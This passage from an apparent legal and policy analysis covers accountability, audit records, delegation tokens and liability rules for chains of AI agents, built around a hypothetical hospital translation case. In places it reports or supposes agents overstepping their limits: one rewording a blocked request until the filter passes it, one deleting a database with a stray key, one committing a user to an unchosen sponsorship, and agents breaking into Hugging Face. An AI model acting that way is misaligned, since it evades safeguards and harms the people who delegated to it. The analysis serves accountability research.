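Suppose the hospital approved C, every company signed the right contract, A sent only the text that needed translating, and D kept it secure. C still mistranslates "every twelve hours" as "every two hours". HIPAA gives a regulator little reason to act, because nobody disclosed the patient's information improperly or failed to protect it.

The GDPR requires personal data to be accurate, and the AEPD includes accuracy among the principles that an agent's autonomy can affect. The patient could argue that the sheet contained inaccurate data about their treatment and claim compensation for the resulting injury. But the hospital's record of the prescription was correct, and the error was in an instruction based on it. A court might decide that the case concerns bad medical advice and belongs under negligence or product liability.

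The argument against C would be weaker still if A had protected the patient's privacy well. A might send C only "one tablet every twelve hours" and the target language. C would then receive no personal data and have no duties under either regime, so data protection law does not cover C's work when the handover is safest under that law. C's mistake could still cause just as much harm.

Contracts can cover the accuracy of the work, but they may make the customer responsible for checking it. The same OpenAI addendum requires customers to test OpenAI's services for accuracy and to let only qualified people use the results in health care. It also disclaims liability for any treatment a patient receives. If B used these terms, it would expect A or the hospital to catch errors in the draft, but the terms would not address C's translation.

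### Approved lists and their cost

The best answer to most of these problems is to make the agent choose from a list of approved services. Suppose the hospital and A approve six translation services. Each one signs a standard BAA or Article 28 contract, names its own subcontractors and agrees to give notice before adding another subcontractor. A's software blocks every other service. The agent can then pick, within seconds, whichever of the six is fastest or best for the patient's language, because people have already made the legal decisions.

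Many of the necessary controls and contract terms already exist. Anthropic's customers can keep each connector off until an administrator enables it, and OpenAI lets administrators choose which customised versions of ChatGPT staff can use. HHS publishes model wording for BAAs, and the European Commission adopted standard clauses for Article 28 in 2021. Those clauses include an optional term that lets a new company join an existing contract if all the parties agree, so A would not need to negotiate a new contract for each translator.

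Such a list also makes the difference between HIPAA and the GDPR less important. Even under HIPAA, A needs a contract with C before sending it anything that identifies the patient, so in practice A has to know its possible subcontractors in advance under either law.

The first drawback is maintenance. If each of the six translators uses five other companies, a European hospital needs up-to-date details on as many as 36 organisations for this one part of the chain. It also has to consider notices of changes and remove services that close or become unsafe. A could do most of this work for all its customers, but the hospital remains responsible for the decision. The AEPD suggests that agents could help monitor suppliers' contracts and terms, which might reduce the work, provided that a person reviews what they find.

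The list would also favour large suppliers. A small translation company may be excellent at one language but have no lawyer to review a BAA and no money for a security audit. If every hospital chooses the same few translators, a breach at one of them will affect far more patients. The list also would not stop C from making mistakes or A's agent from sending an approved translator too much data, so those problems need separate checks.

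The deployer gives up more flexibility on some tasks than on others. A travel company that wants its agent to search thousands of small hotels and tour operators would lose much of the benefit if it had to approve each one. The hospital loses less, because few translation services are suitable for medical records. If none of the six handles the patient's language, the agent can stop and ask for a human translator, whom the hospital may need anyway to check the dose.

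## What records would let anyone trace a harm through the chain?

An investigator can learn from an approved list which translators A's agent could have used for the patient's sheet, but not which one it used or what that company did to the text. The GDPR's sub-processor lists have the same limit, since they describe standing arrangements, not individual tasks. To trace a particular harm, an investigator needs records of the task itself.

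### What ordinary logs leave out

A log is a record that software keeps of its own activity. D's log probably shows that C's account stored a file at 14:02, but it would not show that a hospital had asked for a discharge sheet, or that A's agent had picked C from several translators. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes the same gap in a system where one agent gives a task to a second, which uses a third-party add-on to call an outside service. The service returns sensitive data. The log shows the second agent's call, but not that the first agent started the task or that the software selected the add-on while running.

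Nian and colleagues prove that if a rule depends on a detail that no log entry includes, nobody can determine from the log whether a company followed the rule. For example, if A's log omits the recipient of each request, a regulator cannot use it to check whether every recipient had a BAA. Adding more entries that also omit the recipient would not help.

Records of failed attempts matter too. Suppose A's software blocked a request to C because it included the patient's name, and the agent then reworded the request until the software let it through. A log of only the successful requests would make this look like a routine translation job.

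Some companies cannot reliably tell from their logs whether a person or an agent acted. *When an AI agent acts on its own, who answers for it?* (Stojan, 2026) cites a research note in which 68% of organisations had this problem and 43% relied on shared accounts for their agents. These figures are rough, because the note combines surveys that used different methods and were sponsored by security vendors.

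### Measuring how much of the chain survives

Nian and colleagues propose two measures of how well records identify the parties in an action's responsibility chain, which runs from the party that acted back to the one that made the original request. Attribution completeness is the share of relevant actions for which the records identify the entire chain. Attribution chain depth is the average number of parties identified per action, counting back from the party that acted and stopping at the first gap.

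Suppose A's log links A's own work and B's draft to the hospital's request, but C's log shows only A's account and D's log shows only C's account. No shared reference number connects the logs.

| Action | Full chain | Chain in the records | Parties revealed |
|---|---|---|---:|
| B drafts the sheet | B, A, hospital | B, A, hospital | 3 of 3 |
| C translates it | C, A, hospital | C, A | 2 of 3 |
| D stores it | D, C, A, hospital | D, C | 2 of 4 |
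| A issues it | A, hospital | A, hospital | 2 of 2 |

Two of the four chains are complete, so attribution completeness is 2 ÷ 4, or 50%. Attribution chain depth is (3 + 2 + 2 + 2) ÷ 4, or 2.25, compared with 3 if the records were perfect. If D's log also identified A, the depth would rise to 2.5, but completeness would stay at 50% because the hospital would still be missing.

A score of 50% makes these records look better than they are, because the two broken chains are the ones for the mistranslation and the leak. A company could also raise its score by keeping excellent records of harmless steps. The measures are therefore more useful for finding gaps than for certifying a system. Nian and colleagues also offer no evidence on what score would be good enough.

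### How a delegation credential carries the missing names

One way to fill the gaps is to name the earlier parties in the credential that accompanies each request. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693), a 2020 internet standard by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, distinguishes delegation from impersonation. If a nurse delegates to A's agent, the token identifies both, but if the agent impersonates the nurse, the token makes it indistinguishable from the nurse.

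*AI Identity* (2026), a review of standards for agents, finds that unmodified OAuth pushes agents towards impersonation or fixed keys with overly broad access. The PocketOS agent used such a key.

With delegation, the hospital's chain could work like this:

1. The nurse logs in, and the hospital's login system issues a token that identifies the nurse.
2. A's agent holds a separate token that identifies the agent.
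3. The nurse authorises the agent to prepare one patient's sheet. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes a delegation token for this step, which refers to the other two, sets limits and an expiry time, and carries the user's digital signature so that nobody can forge it.
4. To use C, the agent presents its credentials to an authorisation server, a system that issues tokens. The server returns a new token that works only at C, only for translating this sheet, and only for a few minutes. It names the nurse as the person the work is for and A's agent as the current actor.
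5. To store the sheet, C exchanges that token for an even narrower one that works only at D. C becomes the current actor, and A's agent moves into the history.

The token that D receives would contain roughly this:

```
{
  "iss":   "authorisation-server",
  "aud":   "host-D",
  "exp":   1796481000,
  "sub":   "hospital/nurse-417",
  "scope": "store-sheet-8812",
  "act": {
    "sub": "translation-service-C",
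    "act": {
      "sub": "vendor-A/discharge-agent"
    }
  }
}
```

The first three lines give the issuer, the intended recipient and the expiry time, in seconds since the start of 1970. The next two identify the nurse and the permitted action. The outer "act" entry names the current actor, C, and the entry nested inside it names the earlier actor, A's agent. If D kept this information, it would know which hospital to notify about the leak. But the token doesn't list B, because B returned its draft to A and never passed anything to C. An investigator with only D's token would not learn who wrote the English text.

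The standard has other gaps. It treats earlier actors as "informational only", so D may not consider A's presence in the chain when deciding whether to accept the sheet. The authorisation server also decides whether to issue a token that names more than one party. *Delegation Chain for OAuth 2.0* (Krishnan and Parecki, 2026) adds that the nested entries identify each actor but omit the limits set at each hop, and that the delegating agent never confirms the entries. A could therefore dispute the server's statement that A's agent gave the job to C.

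The record of a handover is harder to forge if both companies must sign it. *Attesting Outputs and Delegation Ancestry in Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) considers what happens if someone steals the signing key of C, the receiving company. If C alone signs the record, the thief can invent handovers from A, but C's key is not enough if A must also sign the complete record. This requires every company to take part, which *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) says is not always enforceable when their systems differ.

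### Support across company boundaries

Token exchange is simplest when everyone uses the same authorisation server, but A, C and D would probably each have their own. *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026) describes a workaround in which A's agent obtains a signed grant from A's server, then presents it to C's server, which issues a token for C's service.

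C's server has to trust A's for this to work. *Cross-Organizational Delegation for Workload and Agent Identity* (Reece, 2026) explains that software can fetch an unfamiliar company's cryptographic keys automatically, but something still has to establish that the keys belong to the real company. An agent that finds translators in the middle of a task has this problem with each new one. With an approved list, A can check each translator's identity once, when signing the contract.

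Current agent protocols do not solve the problem by themselves. MCP recommends OAuth 2.1, but *Overlaying Governance* (2026) finds that this approach does not address repeated delegation or accountability. An April draft at the IETF (2026), the internet standards body, notes that token exchange has no standard way to preserve and check the path through a series of exchanges, including in systems that use MCP or A2A. In August, Reece wrote that no widely deployed mechanism let one organisation check a complete delegation chain from another without contacting the other during the request.

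Several other IETF drafts from 2026 address parts of this gap. *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) offers six versions of a recorded chain, some of which show each recipient only part of it. *An Architecture for Auditing AI Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kuehlewind and Birkholz, 2026) proposes that each company record its own actions and pass along a shared reference number, so that an auditor can join the records later. It also proposes keeping the audit store separate from the agent, because an outsider has little reason to trust an agent's records of itself.

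The draft by Kasselman and colleagues, whose authors work at companies including Amazon Web Services, OpenAI and Okta, has advanced further. By September an IETF working group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft of its own. The July version requires logs that reveal tampering and that record, among other details:

- the agent's verified identity;
- the person or system it acted for;
- the tool or data it tried to use;
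- the requested action and whether the system allowed it;
- the time and a reference number for the transaction.

That minimum would show that A's agent asked C for a translation at 14:01 on a nurse's behalf, but not why the agent chose C or what text they exchanged.

In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is at an earlier stage. In February, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) outlined a possible project to apply existing identity standards to agents. Biometric Update's *NCCoE seeks input on project to apply identity authorization standards* reports that public comments, due by 2 April, would help decide whether NIST ran a demonstration. For now, A could build a traceable chain with partners that agree on the details, but it cannot expect an unfamiliar translator to support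 one.

### Permission and cause

If every token in the hospital's chain was valid, the tokens would show that C had permission to translate the sheet and D had permission to store it, but not that C changed "twelve" to "two" or that D left its server open. A perfect record of permissions can even be misleading, because it may draw attention to a company that lacked a valid token but did its work correctly.

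Reece distinguishes between correct use of delegated authority, misuse within its limits, and action by some other route. The mistranslation happened within C's limits, but the PocketOS deletion happened by another route, since the agent found a key in an unrelated file. A carefully limited delegation token would not have prevented that deletion, which would not have appeared in the token's history.

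To find the cause, an investigator needs the content of each handover. For the overdose, this means B's draft, the text C received and the text C returned. Comparing the three would show where the dose changed. For the leak, the investigator needs different evidence, such as D's security settings and its record of who downloaded the files.

The answer is less clear if A's agent made B's draft ambiguous by shortening it and C then misread it. Nian and colleagues suggest replacing the single chain with a map of which outputs influenced which actions. Such a map could show that A and C both contributed, but not how a court should divide the blame.

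### Can software find the failed step?

Researchers have tested whether language models can read the log of a failed task and identify the cause. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced *Who&When*, a dataset of 184 failures in systems with several agents, each labeled with the responsible agent and the decisive mistake. In one method, a model reads the log entry by entry from the beginning until it finds an error. In another, it repeatedly halves the part of the log it searches.

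The early results were poor. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), the original study reported accuracies of 25.5% and 8.8% for finding the right step in the dataset's two parts. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) found that GPT-4o, a model from 2024, often identified the right agent but the wrong step in the harder part. It got the agent right in 59.8% of cases and the step right in only 6.9%.

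Newer models do much better. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested five commercial models on *Who&When*, whose short logs average 9 steps and long ones 29.

| Model | Right agent, short logs | Right step, short logs | Right agent, long logs | Right step, long logs |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 62% | 51% | 57% | 25% |
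| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65% | 52% | 68% | 36% |
| Sonnet 5 | 57% | 43% | 68% | 29% |
| Opus 4.8 | 62% | 46% | 79% | 39% |
| Opus 5 | 67% | 51% | 82% | 36% |

The percentages for long logs are consistent with a test set of only 28 cases, so the gap between Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 in finding the decisive step may be a single log. OpenAI and Anthropic have released newer models since the test. Even so, the best model tested missed the decisive step in about six of every ten long logs.

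A model's internal activity may contain information that its answers leave out. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of small open models with up to 7 billion parameters. On short logs, the largest model found the right step at most 14% of the time when asked directly, but the classifier found it 48% of the time. An investigator would need access to a commercial model's internal workings to use this technique on it.

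Logs from a single agent are much easier to trace. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) used 1,750 logs from systems with several agents in its tests and excluded single-agent logs because models already solved nearly all of them. Handovers between agents therefore seem to cause much of the difficulty.

The task also assumes that each failure has one decisive mistake, which is often doubtful. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) defines the failed step as the earliest point after which failure was inevitable. If a pharmacist could still have caught the wrong dose, C's mistranslation did not make the overdose inevitable, so the failed step would come later, perhaps when the nurse handed over an unchecked sheet. But a court could hold both C and the hospital responsible. *DeFA* (2026) notes that some cases in a newer version of the dataset have several acceptable answers. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026)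 suggests extending the standard task to cover combined causes.

These tools could help an investigator decide where to look first, but they are too unreliable to prove fault. They also need a log that someone has already assembled. In the hospital's chain, A, B, C and D each hold part of that log, and the tools cannot analyse C's part if C refuses to share it.

### Srinivasan's case for mandatory records

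Srinivasan wants regulators to require a record at every handover between agents. The record would show which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and which developer built it. A common identity standard would link each agent to its developer, because even a complete log is of little use if nobody knows who built the agent it names. Srinivasan also asks legislators to decide how developers should share liability.

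Srinivasan argues that voluntary work has already produced many of the tools needed to trace a harm. OpenTelemetry, a project that standardises software monitoring, has published common formats for recording agents' actions and tool calls, and MCP and A2A define how the messages travel. In Srinivasan's view, a legal duty to use these tools is missing. Drawing on experience with automated trading and networks of connected devices, Srinivasan suggests that companies have to build in traceability before a failure, because they cannot reliably reconstruct events afterwards.

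The strongest reason to mandate record-keeping is that the company with the most useful evidence may have the least interest in keeping it. A could require C by contract to keep records, but a patient could not.

However, the proposal's wording is too narrow for the hospital's chain. It covers handovers between agents, but C may be an ordinary translation program and D is only a storage company. A rule that covered every transfer of the data, whether or not the recipient was an agent, would include both. The record should also include the services that A's agent considered and the rule it used to choose among them. Otherwise the patient could prove that A used C but not that A chose carelessly.

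### Cost, trade secrets and privacy

Recording requests need not slow an agent down much. Nian and colleagues report that Aegis, a tool some of them built, checked each request and created a signed record with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A language model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond. But Aegis records the immediate caller more reliably than the earlier parties, and the researchers have not yet demonstrated a complete audit of a working system. Storing records for years and making different companies' systems compatible would cost more than the delay, and those costs would be hardest on small suppliers. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* suggests keeping full records for risky actions and summaries for the rest. For example, the hospital would keep a full record for a discharge sheet but only a summary of a request for its opening hours.

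Companies also have legitimate secrets, which are a good reason not to send every record to every participant. A's instructions to B may contain years of work on how to write a clear sheet, and a complete record of the chain would reveal C's customers to D. But secrecy is a weak reason to keep no records, since each company could hold its own and disclose them only to a regulator or under a court order, with protection for confidential material.

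Privacy is the hardest objection to answer. If A, B and C each log the full text of every request, someone could steal the patient's diagnosis from three more places. The Drift thieves searched this kind of stored text for passwords. Agents often send more data than a task needs, and full logs would preserve the excess. Nian and colleagues acknowledge that detailed audit records can conflict with the GDPR's limits on collecting data, but do not establish which privacy protections would leave the records good enough for an audit.

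Tokens create a smaller version of the same problem. Jones and colleagues advise including as little personal data as possible and sometimes replacing the user's name with a pseudonym. Kasselman and colleagues recommend logging a token's identifier or hash instead of the token itself. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from data, and any change to the data changes it.

The same technique could reduce the medical text in the logs. The hospital has to keep the discharge sheet in the patient's record anyway, and A could store B's English draft beside it. C would then need to keep only signed hashes of the text it received and the text it returned. After the overdose, an investigator could hash the two stored documents and compare the results with C's hashes. If they matched, C could not plausibly deny that it had received "twelve" and returned "two".

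Dosage instructions are short, so a thief could calculate the hashes of all the likely ones and look for a match. To prevent this, the companies would need to mix a secret random value into each text before hashing it, and the hospital would need to keep that value with the sheet. Hashing also works only if the hospital keeps the documents, because nobody can recover a lost text from its hash. A hash that someone can link to a patient may still count as personal data under the GDPR, so C would need to set a fixed date for deleting even these records, late enough for an injured patient to bring a claim.

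## Which party should bear the loss in a long chain?

Complete records could show that vendor A sent too much of a patient's file, that translation service C never checked its host, and that host D left its server open, but they would not settle who pays. If a firm at fault cannot pay its share, another firm or the patient bears it. Five proposals from 2026 would assign the loss differently, and an example with round numbers makes them easier to compare.

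### One loss under three rules

Suppose the leak costs a patient €1,000,000. A court finds that the hospital took proper care and attributes 20% of the loss to A, 30% to C and 50% to D. D can pay only €100,000. The example ignores legal costs.

If the law divides liability by fault, each firm owes only its own share. A pays €200,000, C pays €300,000 and D pays the €100,000 it has. The patient recovers €600,000 and bears the remaining €400,000.

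Under joint and several liability, as in the GDPR, the patient can collect the whole sum from A or C, and the firm that pays can then seek contributions from the others. A and C must absorb D's missing €400,000. If they split it in proportion to their fault, A takes on another €160,000 and C another €240,000. If the law instead leaves the whole gap with the firm the patient happened to sue, A would bear €600,000 in total if the patient sued A, and C would bear €700,000 if the patient sued C.

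Under full first-hop liability, the patient collects everything from A, the first company the hospital handed the work to. A then claims from C, and C from D. If each firm is liable to the firm that hired it for its own mistakes and for those of any firm it hired, C owes A €800,000 but gets only €100,000 back from D.

| Rule | Patient recovers | A finally bears | C finally bears | D finally bears |
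|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Shares by fault | €600,000 | €200,000 | €300,000 | €100,000 |
| Joint and several, with the gap split by fault | €1,000,000 | €360,000 | €540,000 | €100,000 |
| Full first-hop liability with recourse | €1,000,000 | €200,000 | €700,000 | €100,000 |

If D could pay its full €500,000, the patient would recover everything under all three rules, and the firms would bear the same losses of €200,000, €300,000 and €500,000. The choice of rule therefore matters mainly when a firm cannot pay, though it also determines who has to sue.

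Now suppose C's contract with D caps D's liability at €50,000. The patient never signed that contract, so the cap does not limit the patient's claim against D, and each party's loss under shares by fault stays the same. Under joint and several liability, if the patient collects everything from C, C can recover only €50,000 from D. C's final loss rises to €590,000 if C alone bears the shortfall caused by the cap it accepted. Under first-hop liability, C's loss rises to €750,000.

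The cap shifts more of the loss onto C when D is rich. If D could easily pay €500,000 but its liability to C was capped at €50,000, C would bear €750,000 under first-hop liability, compared with €300,000 without the cap. By accepting D's terms, C has in effect insured D against D's own mistakes. If C had also capped its own liability to A at €100,000, and A had no claim outside that contract, A would bear €900,000, or nine-tenths of the loss, although it was responsible for only a fifth of the harm. C and D would bear €50,000 each.

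### Making the firm that delegates pay

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes a rule close to first-hop liability. Its "liability firebreak" is a point, fixed in advance by contract, at which an agent must either assume full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask a human to renew its authority. In practice, A would have to assume the liability for its agent.

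The researchers argue that the person at the start of a long chain can't reasonably be expected to audit a company several hops away. A firm that accepts a task should answer for all of it, even when a subcontractor is at fault. The researchers want stricter firebreaks for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database, than for drafting an email.

Tomašev and colleagues call the liability "non-transitive", which could mean that A would have no recourse against C. Such a rule would be a mistake, because A would bear the whole €1,000,000, and C and D would have little financial reason to be careful. But elsewhere in the paper they describe liability that passes along the contracts, with each firm claiming from the next, as in the example.

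The option to ask a human is the weak part of the proposal, because A could shed its liability by getting a busy nurse to click "approve" without thinking. The researchers warn against a "moral crumple zone", where people with no real control are in the chain only to absorb blame. They also warn that people who receive too many requests stop reading them, and suggest interrupting people only when a task is risky or uncertain. Even then, an approval should shift liability only if the person had enough information and time to refuse.

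Thorough checks also cost money. Tomašev and colleagues worry that safe delegation could become a luxury, and that agents that skip checks would win customers by being faster and cheaper. They therefore want compulsory minimum checks for tasks such as financial transactions and handling health data.

### Finding the firm that could have prevented the harm

A firebreak also makes A pay when A could have done nothing about D's server. *Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) would instead place responsibility on the party best able to prevent, monitor or control the risk. The agent's provider would answer for actions the user had not authorised and for missing logs. The platform the agent uses would answer for careless login or interface security, and the user for fraudulent instructions or for knowingly overriding a warning. An independent body that certified the agent would answer for a grossly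 negligent review.

The economic reasoning is that a provider spends too little on safety when some of the harm falls on other people, and liability makes the provider bear that harm. But the paper's mathematical model addresses a different question, whether an online platform may stop customers from using agents in their own accounts. In 13 of 14 versions, a right to use certified agents gave better results than either a platform veto or an unrestricted right. The researchers chose the model's numbers to illustrate how it works, and say that it does not produce a unique liability rule. The principle about the best-placed party therefore rests on general reasoning, not on the model.

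Several parties in a chain may be well placed to prevent a loss, as PocketOS, Cursor and Railway all were before the database deletion. The leak is easier to assign because D was best placed to secure its own server. But if D alone owed the patient compensation, the patient would recover only €100,000. The principle is therefore more useful for dividing a loss among firms afterwards than for deciding whom an injured person may sue.

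*Acting with AI* offers a more detailed way to divide fault between an agent's user and its developer. A court would examine the log of the harmful step and ask four questions:

- Did a person set a goal?
- Does a series of logged steps connect that goal to the harm?
- Did the agent stay within its permissions?
- Did it do something high-risk without asking for confirmation?

In one of the paper's examples, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot, or at least some meetings, at the World Economic Forum in Davos. While he slept, the agent agreed to a corporate sponsorship of 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. He said he could not pay that amount, and eventually paid nearly €4,000 to attend. The sponsorship served his goal, but he had not chosen it. Under this approach, the developer or deployer could be liable if the agent had no spending limit or confirmation step. The user would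 share the fault if he had knowingly given the agent general authority to pay.

*Acting with AI* compares an agent that pursues a goal nobody gave it to an employee on a frolic, and would hold the developer strictly liable for a defective design. DeMott's view of software rules out this comparison, but a court could find the design defective without relying on it.

In the hospital's chain, the test gives a sensible answer about A. The hospital set the goal, A's agent chose C as a means, and the agent should have asked before sending a patient's record to an unknown company. But the test offers little help in dividing the rest of the loss between C and D, and it depends on logs that the likely defendant keeps. The paper's remedy is for courts to hold missing or altered logs against the company that controlled them. That would help against A, but a gap in C's log does not prove what D did.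 The paper also accepts that finding the right firm at fault does not help the victim if that firm cannot pay, and that strict liability, compulsory insurance or a compensation fund would then work better.

### Looking to whoever runs the model or accepts the result

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a forum post responding to the incident, proposes that whoever runs a model should be liable for what it does as if they had done it themselves, however careful they were. Under this rule, Anthropic would be liable if it ran Claude on Google's hardware, and Google would be liable if it ran the Chinese model Kimi on its own hardware. The victim would not have to show what went wrong inside the system.

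A commenter gave another reason for the proposal. Under a negligence rule, a company that studies its model's dangers and then releases the model creates evidence against itself. Strict liability removes this incentive to avoid studying the dangers, because the company pays whether or not it knew about them.

The post would also apply the rule to criminal law and treat an AI's apparent intent as the company's. Several commenters thought this went too far. One said that a dog's owner should pay for a bite, but the law should not treat the owner as having bitten someone on purpose. Another problem is that a firm could run its model through a shell company with few assets, which would leave the victim in the same position as a patient who can sue only D.

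The proposal fits delegation chains poorly because it makes whoever runs the model liable. Model provider B runs the model behind A's agent, so B would be liable for the choice of C, although A built the agent and decided which services it could reach. D runs no AI, so the proposal would not cover its open server.

Burgess (2026), in *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence*, puts responsibility on the party that accepts a request or a result, a rule he calls the Downstream Principle. He bases it on Promise Theory, a way of analysing systems with independent parts, in which nobody can make a promise on another's behalf. A supplier can only offer something, and the recipient decides whether to rely on it. "Downstream" means the recipient, which can be either party to a delegation, because one receives the request and the other receives the result.

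C would therefore be responsible for accepting the sheet, D for accepting the files, and A for accepting the translation that came back. Railway would be responsible for accepting the request to delete PocketOS's data. The principle has a practical advantage because the recipient has the last chance to check something before relying on it. A, for example, could have compared the doses in the two versions of the sheet. Burgess also gives an agent's owner "the ultimate responsibility" for the agent, including for harm it causes to outsiders.

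But he gives the end user final responsibility for using the chain at all. That is reasonable if the end user is the hospital, but unfair if it is the patient, who was the last to accept the sheet, could not read the original and had no say in who translated it. Accepting a result is also a weaker reason to hold the recipient responsible when they cannot see what shaped it. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) gives the example of a shopping agent whose developer secretly configured it to favour shops that share their revenue. It also summarises work by the law professor Christina Lee, who calls such developers "shadow principals" and argues that agency law has no clear category for them.

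### Effects on checking, insuring and delegating

Suppose the €1,000,000 leak has a 1% chance of happening each year, so preventing it is worth €10,000 a year. Preventing it would save D only €1,000 a year, because D cannot lose more than the €100,000 it has. If better security cost €2,000 a year, D would have no financial reason to buy it.

A and C would have to push D to do so. Together they would save €5,000 a year under shares by fault and €9,000 under either of the other rules. Under first-hop liability, €7,000 of that saving would go to C, which chose D and can write conditions into its contract with D. Joint and several liability would divide the saving more evenly, with €3,600 for A and €5,400 for C, although A may never have heard of D.

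The rules differ more sharply on insurance. Insurance for D's half of the loss would cost €5,000 a year if the insurer charged only the expected cost. The policy would save D €1,000 and, under first-hop liability, save C the other €4,000, so the two could share the premium. Real premiums are higher because insurers have expenses, but C might be willing to pay extra to avoid a loss that could ruin it. Under shares by fault, the €4,000 benefit goes to the patient, who has no part in the negotiation.

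Dividing the loss by fault also rewards firms for handing risky work to companies that cannot pay. If A stored the sheets itself and made D's mistake, A would owe D's €500,000 as well as its own share. By using C and D, A avoids that debt, and the patient loses €400,000. First-hop liability reduces this incentive because A has to cover whatever it cannot recover from C.

The cost falls hardest on small firms in the middle of the chain. If C had €500,000 in assets, it would survive the leak if the loss were shared by fault, with €200,000 left. It would fail under both other rules, and A would have to cover what C could not pay. Those two rules would therefore favour large suppliers, as approved lists do, unless small ones could afford insurance.

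A compulsory deposit would be worse for them. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a firm accepting a task should first put money into escrow, where a neutral party holds it until the work passes a check. To cover its share, D would have to deposit €500,000, which it does not have. Insurance for the same amount might cost several thousand euros a year. Zhang and Xu would let providers of high-risk agents use either insurance or a bond, but recognise that strict entry requirements can shut out competitors.

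For medical records, first-hop liability with recourse looks like the best of the three rules. The patient has one defendant that the hospital can identify, and any shortfall falls first on the firm that hired D. The rule works only if A can pay, so A should have to carry insurance. The case for it is weaker for low-stakes tasks such as booking travel, where customers might prefer more choice with less protection.

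### What insurers cover and exclude

This assumes that firms can buy insurance for what their agents do. General liability policies in the United States traditionally pay when a business causes bodily injury or property damage. In January 2026 the Insurance Services Office (ISO), a unit of Verisk that writes standard policy wording, introduced three forms that exclude generative AI risks. Jones Day (2026) stresses that insurers can choose whether to use them. *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (Insurance Journal, 2026) reports that one form, CG 40 47, excludes bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury arising from generative AI. A lawyer told the magazine that more and more insurers were filing with state regulators to use the forms. *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks* reports that commercial insurers have moved from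 discussing such exclusions to implementing them.

The definition is broad. Big "I"'s *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures* quotes it as a system "trained on data with the ability to create content or responses". B's model clearly fits, and so would most modern translation software. If A's policy has this exclusion, it might cover A for a visitor who trips in its office but not for a patient who takes the wrong dose. Jones Day points out that other policies could still cover some AI losses, including cyber insurance and insurance for errors in technology services.

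Cyber insurance is better suited to the leak than to the overdose. Claims Journal's *As AI Agents Go Rogue, Cyber Insurers Are Adapting Their Policies* (2026), a Reuters report, explains that most cyber policies are written to cover a specific security event, such as unauthorised access. The theft of files from D's server is such an event, but there may be no such event when an agent uses access that A deliberately gave it to send a whole medical record to C.

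Most cyber insurers were clarifying their policies in August rather than adding exclusions, according to Claims Journal. But some were discussing two exclusions that matter for chains. The first is for losses that a single model or platform causes at many organisations at once, as a fault in B's model could. The second is for losses from an agent that works as designed but makes a costly decision, which some insurers may not regard as a cyber event. Insurers also have few past claims on which to base prices.

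Specialist insurance policies are starting to fill the gap. Armilla AI, Munich Re and AXA XL cover risks such as false outputs and models that perform worse than promised. *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* (Bacudo, 2026) describes a policy that went on sale in November for small and medium-sized US businesses. It can apply when an AI tool exceeds its authorised scope, acts without a required approval, exposes data or produces unsafe output. It may pay for the firm's own losses and for claims by others, including those for bodily injury.

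Cowbell bases its terms partly on how closely a business monitors its AI tools, how much authority they have and what controls govern them. This could reward the precautions a liability rule is meant to encourage. But in all three of Cowbell's example claims, the customer's own agent makes the mistake, such as paying cancelled and duplicate invoices or filing tax returns with outdated rates. A would need to ask whether the policy also covers an error by C, a separate company that A's agent found for itself.

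The start-up Harbor links insurance more closely to control. Insurance Business' *AI exclusions are spreading* (2026) reports that Harbor has raised $10 million to monitor every agent a company runs, block harmful actions and insure the remaining risk. Such a monitor could stop A's agent from contacting an unapproved translator, but it would not show what C did with the sheet.

### The AI AGENT Act

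The AI AGENT Act, which Senator Mark Warner introduced in the US Senate on 21 July 2026, would restrict delegation directly (U.S. Congress, *Artificial Intelligence Access, Gatekeeper Exchange, and Nondiscriminatory Transfer Act of 2026*, 2026). It would give consumers a right to use agents of their choice on large online platforms and, in return, impose duties on those agents and their providers. A typical case would be a consumer's agent shopping or managing an account on a large website. The bill would not apply to the hospital's internal software.

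The June discussion draft, Office of Senator Mark Warner's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), defines a large platform as one with more than 50 million US customers or subscribers. An agent would have to:

- protect the user's data, and use them only for the task;
- avoid benefiting itself at the user's expense, and avoid foreseeable harm to the user;
- follow the user's directions and reasonable expectations;
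- act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person;
- keep real-time records and show them to the user on request.

No contract or consent form could waive these duties. The draft also bars an agent from passing its authority to another company, or to another company's AI system, without the user's "express, specific, and revocable authorization". The recipient would then have the same duties as the first agent, similar to the flow-down duties in HIPAA and the GDPR. This restriction is stricter than a liability firebreak, because a provider would still have to ask the user even if it accepted full liability. It would have the same weakness as a firebreak if users approved every request without reading it. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) does not mention this restriction in its summary of the duties in the bill as introduced.

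Under the draft, providers would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission, which could remove those that broke the rules. The agency would count each affected user as a separate violation when it set a fine, so one fault in a popular agent could lead to a very large fine. A provider would have to take reasonable measures to make its agents comply, and would be responsible for a pattern of violations by any of them. If a recognised independent body certified the provider, it would be presumed to have complied unless others showed otherwise.

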